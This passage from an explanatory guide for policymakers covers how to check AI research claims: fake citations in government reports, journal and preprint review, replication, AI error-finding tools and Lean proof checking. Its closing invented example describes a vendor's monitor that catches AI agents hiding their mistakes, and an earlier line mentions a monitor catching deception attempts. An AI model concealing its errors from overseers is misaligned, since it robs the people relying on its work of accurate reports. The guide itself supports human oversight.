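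Another provision of the order, which may matter more for AI, discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are relevant to the decision. Someone has to decide which AI risks count as highly unlikely, and expert estimates of those risks vary widely. The order also puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that this would let political officials overrule research they disliked. An appointee could apply the standards more strictly to evidence that AI is dangerous than to evidence that it is safe.

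### References to works that don't exist

These systems work only if someone opens the sources. The day before President Trump signed the order, a presidential commission on children's health released a report with hundreds of references. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that at least seven of the cited works did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who was listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version.

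Other governments have had the same problem:

- In South Africa, the government withdrew its draft national AI policy after the discovery of invented references.
- In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a government report on the welfare system. A university researcher had noticed references to works that didn't exist, and the report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of a language model.
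- In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, a plan for the education system contained at least 15 invented references. It also called for the ethical use of AI in schools.

In the US and Australian cases, people outside the government found the errors by looking up the references. The South African case is the most awkward, because the policy was supposed to guide how the country uses AI.

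Looking up references takes much less work than judging research, so even a government department that can't afford a panel of experts could do it before publication. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues thank a named assistant for "quality control and formatting of citations."

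## Which faster checks could supplement journal and conference review?

Looking up a reference shows that a source exists, but the source may still be wrong. Other checks test the research itself, and most are faster than the four months NeurIPS takes to decide on a paper.

### A journal without deadlines

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal launched in 2022, takes submissions almost all year, so authors don't have to wait for a conference deadline. Three reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it, and the journal posts their reviews online. TMLR says it puts technical correctness ahead of "subjective significance". Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers mainly ask whether the evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. In principle, acceptance by TMLR is therefore better evidence that a paper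 is correct than acceptance by a conference.

TMLR is only somewhat faster than a conference. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) report in the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* that conference-length papers took a median of 97 days from submission to decision, compared with 126 at NeurIPS that year. They estimate that decisions would take 60 to 70 days if every reviewer and editor met every deadline. Robertson (2026) examined 4,865 submissions in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* and found that 82.5% of decisions missed TMLR's target of about five weeks after the third review. The rejection rate was about 28% whether authors waited three weeks or two months, and Robertson concludes that the extra time is pure delay. But some of it may have gone into improving papers that TMLR then accepted.

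There is no sign yet that TMLR's emphasis on correctness leads to fewer errors. The AI checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran flagged potentially substantive mistakes in a larger share of TMLR papers than of NeurIPS or ICLR papers. The higher share doesn't show that TMLR's reviewers are worse, because the journal allows longer papers, which have more room for mistakes. TMLR is also small, with about 1,800 submissions in 2024, while NeurIPS received 17 times as many in 2026.

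### Public reviews of preprints

PREreview, a non-profit website, lets researchers publish reviews of preprints without a journal's invitation. Reviews can appear within days and are free to read. But nobody has to review any particular preprint, so papers by unknown authors can easily go unreviewed. PREreview charts the number of reviews it publishes each year, which measures how active its reviewers are but not how many errors they catch.

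eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, has a more organised version. Since 2023 its editors have chosen which preprints to send to reviewers, then published the reviews beside the paper without accepting or rejecting it. A short assessment rates the strength of the evidence on a fixed scale from "inadequate" to "exceptional". A policy reader can understand that rating without following the methods. The drawback for authors is that eLife lost its impact factor, a measure of a journal's citations that many universities use in hiring, because it also publishes papers with poor ratings.

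In machine learning, ICLR comes closest to this model, since anyone can search its public reviews by title. An official who finds an impressive preprint on arXiv may learn from those reviews that reviewers have already explained its flaws.

The best evidence that public criticism works quickly comes from biomedicine. Science Chronicle (2025) reports a study in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. But preprint servers may also act faster because they can mark a paper as withdrawn without a journal's formal investigation. The medians also cover only papers whose faults somebody found.

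### A conference track for refutations

Because some errors take months to find, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that machine learning conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers. Researchers whose work was criticized would take part in the review.

Schaeffer and colleagues give examples of prize-winning work that other researchers later disputed. ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 to a method that was supposed to train models without exposing private data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that it protected privacy no better than a simple baseline. In another case, researchers warned that AI models would rapidly get worse as they learned from text written by earlier models. Critics pointed out that those experiments had discarded all the human-written data at each step, which developers are unlikely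 to do. With a realistic mixture of human and AI text, the models hardly got worse.

Critics can already post on blogs or social media, but readers of the original paper may never see the criticism. One published critique that Schaeffer's team cites has 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes. Conferences also rarely have a way to attach a correction to a paper or force its withdrawal.

A refutations track would give criticism the same standing as the original work, but it would be slow because a critic would have to do the research, wait for the next deadline, and then go through several months of review. The team proposed a pilot because there was little evidence on how well such a track would work. Several of the team's examples come from its members' own disputes with other researchers, so they had something to gain from the proposal.

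### Rules for reproducible research

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want policymakers to demand higher standards from AI research, or at least from research used for policy. They recommend three practices:

- Researchers should register their predictions and experiments publicly before they run them, so that they can't present a surprise as something they predicted.
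- They should use larger samples and report the uncertainty.
- They should publish negative results.

Larger samples often take little extra effort in AI research. If a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. With 1,600 questions, it falls to two. Registering a study in advance takes more effort. In a survey that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite, researchers said registration made projects longer and more stressful, though they still recommended it. Cheating is also easier in AI than in medicine, because a team can run an experiment overnight and register it the next morning.

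Their main warning comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply when a country's debt passes certain levels, and politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, but in an issue of conference papers that skipped the journal's usual peer review. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, later obtained the spreadsheet behind it and found missing data and calculation errors. The case is therefore a better argument for sharing data than for any of the three practices.

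Its effect on policy is also easy to exaggerate. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention an argument that the paper helped to justify the eurozone's 2012 treaty, which limits government debt to 60% of GDP, but that limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

They also point to large projects that repeated earlier studies. Only 36% of 100 psychology results held up, and in cancer biology the effects were on average 85% smaller than originally reported. These figures show how unreliable research can be without strict standards, but they don't measure how much the standards would help.

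### Tests by outsiders

A replication can range from rerunning the original code to running a new experiment on a different system. Rerunning the code can take just hours and catches misreported numbers, but not bugs in the code, since the rerun repeats them. A new experiment takes longer but can show whether the result holds more widely, as when another team tried Apple's puzzles on a Google model.

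AI agents are making this work cheaper, but a failed attempt is hard to interpret, as it was in the *RECLAIM* tests. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI agents completed about 24% of the work of replicating leading ICML papers and doctoral students completed less than half. Much of the difficulty is in rebuilding software from a written description.

For claims about a company's latest model, the most useful outside checks probably come from groups with early access. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested some models before release, by agreement with the companies. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results, warning that they had limited time and resources. The institutes have technical staff and no product to sell, but companies decide how much access to give them. The institutes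 also mostly run their own tests of a model's abilities instead of repeating the company's experiments, so their reports may not cover the claim a policymaker wants to check.

### AI tools that look for errors

An AI tool can read a paper in minutes. Researchers test these tools by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the tools find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 357 planted errors in 30 recent arXiv preprints, half in machine learning and half in astrophysics. Some errors were subtle, such as a changed decimal, and others were blatant, such as an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used 100 planted errors in ten psychology papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) used 145 planted errors in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and tested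 two older models that anyone can download.

| Test | Field | Best result | Worst result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% | 2% | Under 10% for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% | Under 3% | Under 10% for most systems |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | 30% | Not measured |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | 25% | 6% | Not reported |
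| Bianchi and colleagues | Machine learning | 60% (one system) | | 17% of the mistakes it flagged |

The choice of model matters most. When Zubeldia's team gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models tuned for reviewing papers found almost none.

The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. Alharbi's models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. They gave about the same overall scores to papers that ICLR's reviewers had clearly rejected as to papers the reviewers had clearly accepted, and half of their reviews based on text alone described figures they hadn't seen. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 also did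 better when asked to find errors than when asked to review the paper.

Combining models catches more errors. Litvak's best system found 71 at about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. This is a serious weakness for policy readers, because selective reporting is one of the main risks in company research.

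The false-alarm rates are less certain than the hit rates. Zubeldia's team counted only clear-cut objections, and AI models judged most of them. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and somebody would have to go through them.

As an invented example, suppose 30% of preprints contain a serious error that is visible in the text. Suppose also that a good tool finds 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers. The chance of a serious error rises to 77% if the tool flags a paper and falls to 9% if it finds nothing. If a tool that finds only 12% of errors finds nothing, the chance stays just under 30%. Errors that occur naturally may be harder to find than planted ones. And if the authors made up the data, as in the MIT materials study, a tool that reads only the paper can't compare the data with the underlying records.

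### When a computer can check the proof

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole argument. A mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Users have to trust the kernel but not the proof, according to Subramanian's *Lean* (2026), notes from an MIT course. A proof by an unknown student gets the same check as one by a famous professor. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this kind of checking as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

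On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

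If the code passes the check, the theorem stated in the code is true, but the reader still has to make sure that it is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

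The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Someone could state a theorem about "every even number that is also odd", and Lean would accept a proof of it because no such numbers exist.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the main result.

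For some theorems, comparing the two statements takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a much larger one. Lean lets an author declare something true without proving it, so a reader should also check whether the proof rests on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an account of one in August 2026. But anyone with the skills and a big enough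 computer can run all of these checks, and none depends on OpenAI's reputation.

### Why most safety claims can't be proved this way

Most claims about AI safety are empirical. They describe how a system behaved in a test, or predict how it will behave in use. If a company reports that its monitor caught 48 of 50 attempts at deception, Lean can confirm that this is 96%, but not that the company ran 50 tests, that the attempts were realistic, or that the next model will behave the same way.

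A few safety claims are mathematical, such as a theorem about a training method or a guarantee that a small piece of software meets its specification. The proof assistant Lean can check these claims. Proof alone cannot show whether the assumptions fit the system people actually use, so readers must still ask that.

Selective publication is also far more harmful in empirical research than in mathematics. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published work on 372. The failures don't make the successful proofs any less correct. But suppose a company ran 4,000 safety experiments and published only those with a statistically significant result. At the usual 5% threshold, about 200 would pass by chance even if none of the effects were real.

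### Five questions for a policy reader

An official with an hour or two can't repeat an experiment, but can usually answer these questions:

1. What is the paper's status, and which version is this? arXiv lists every version and any withdrawal notice. A search of OpenReview may turn up reviews from ICLR or TMLR. The official should write down the version number and date, and check again just before the brief goes out.
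2. Can outsiders get the data and code? If not, the claim rests on the authors' word. The official can also ask two AI models from different companies to list specific errors, then check each one against the paper. For a formal proof, the question is who has compared the code with the theorem.
3. Who else has tested the claim? Only people who collected or examined evidence of their own should count.
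4. Who gains if readers believe it? This includes the authors' employer and funders. The official should also ask whether the authors would have published the opposite result.
5. What decision depends on it? A preprint may be good enough for a small trial that can be cancelled, but not for a rule that is hard to undo.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company called Larkfield AI posts a preprint about a monitor that reports when AI agents hide their mistakes. The monitor caught 48 of 50 staged attempts. A government office that uses AI agents to process benefit claims wants to know whether the monitor could replace its human checkers.

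The paper is a preprint with no reviews on OpenReview. Its first version reported a perfect score on 40 tests. The second, from April 2026, reports 48 out of 50, and the 95% interval for that score runs from about 87% to 99%. The official cites the second version because its results differ from the first.

Larkfield has released the monitor's code but not the test records. Two AI models find no serious errors in the text. The official notices that the paper omits how often the monitor wrongly flagged an honest agent, a kind of gap that AI tools tend to miss.

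Two well-known researchers have praised the paper online, but neither has seen the test records. A university team tried the monitor on a different company's agent, and it caught 31 of 50 attempts. Because the agents differ, that result doesn't prove Larkfield wrong. But the office's own agent comes from a third company, so Larkfield's 96% may not apply to it either.

Larkfield sells the monitor, so it gains from a high score. The university team has nothing to sell.

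If the office dismisses its checkers and the monitor fails, people could wrongly lose their benefits before anybody notices. If it runs the monitor alongside the checkers for three months, it risks little and finds out how well the monitor works on its own agent. The official writes:

Larkfield AI, which sells the monitor, reports in an unreviewed preprint (version 2, April 2026) that it caught 48 of 50 staged attempts by an AI agent to hide mistakes. A university team caught only 31 of 50 with a different agent. We therefore recommend trying the monitor for three months alongside our human checkers, without replacing them.
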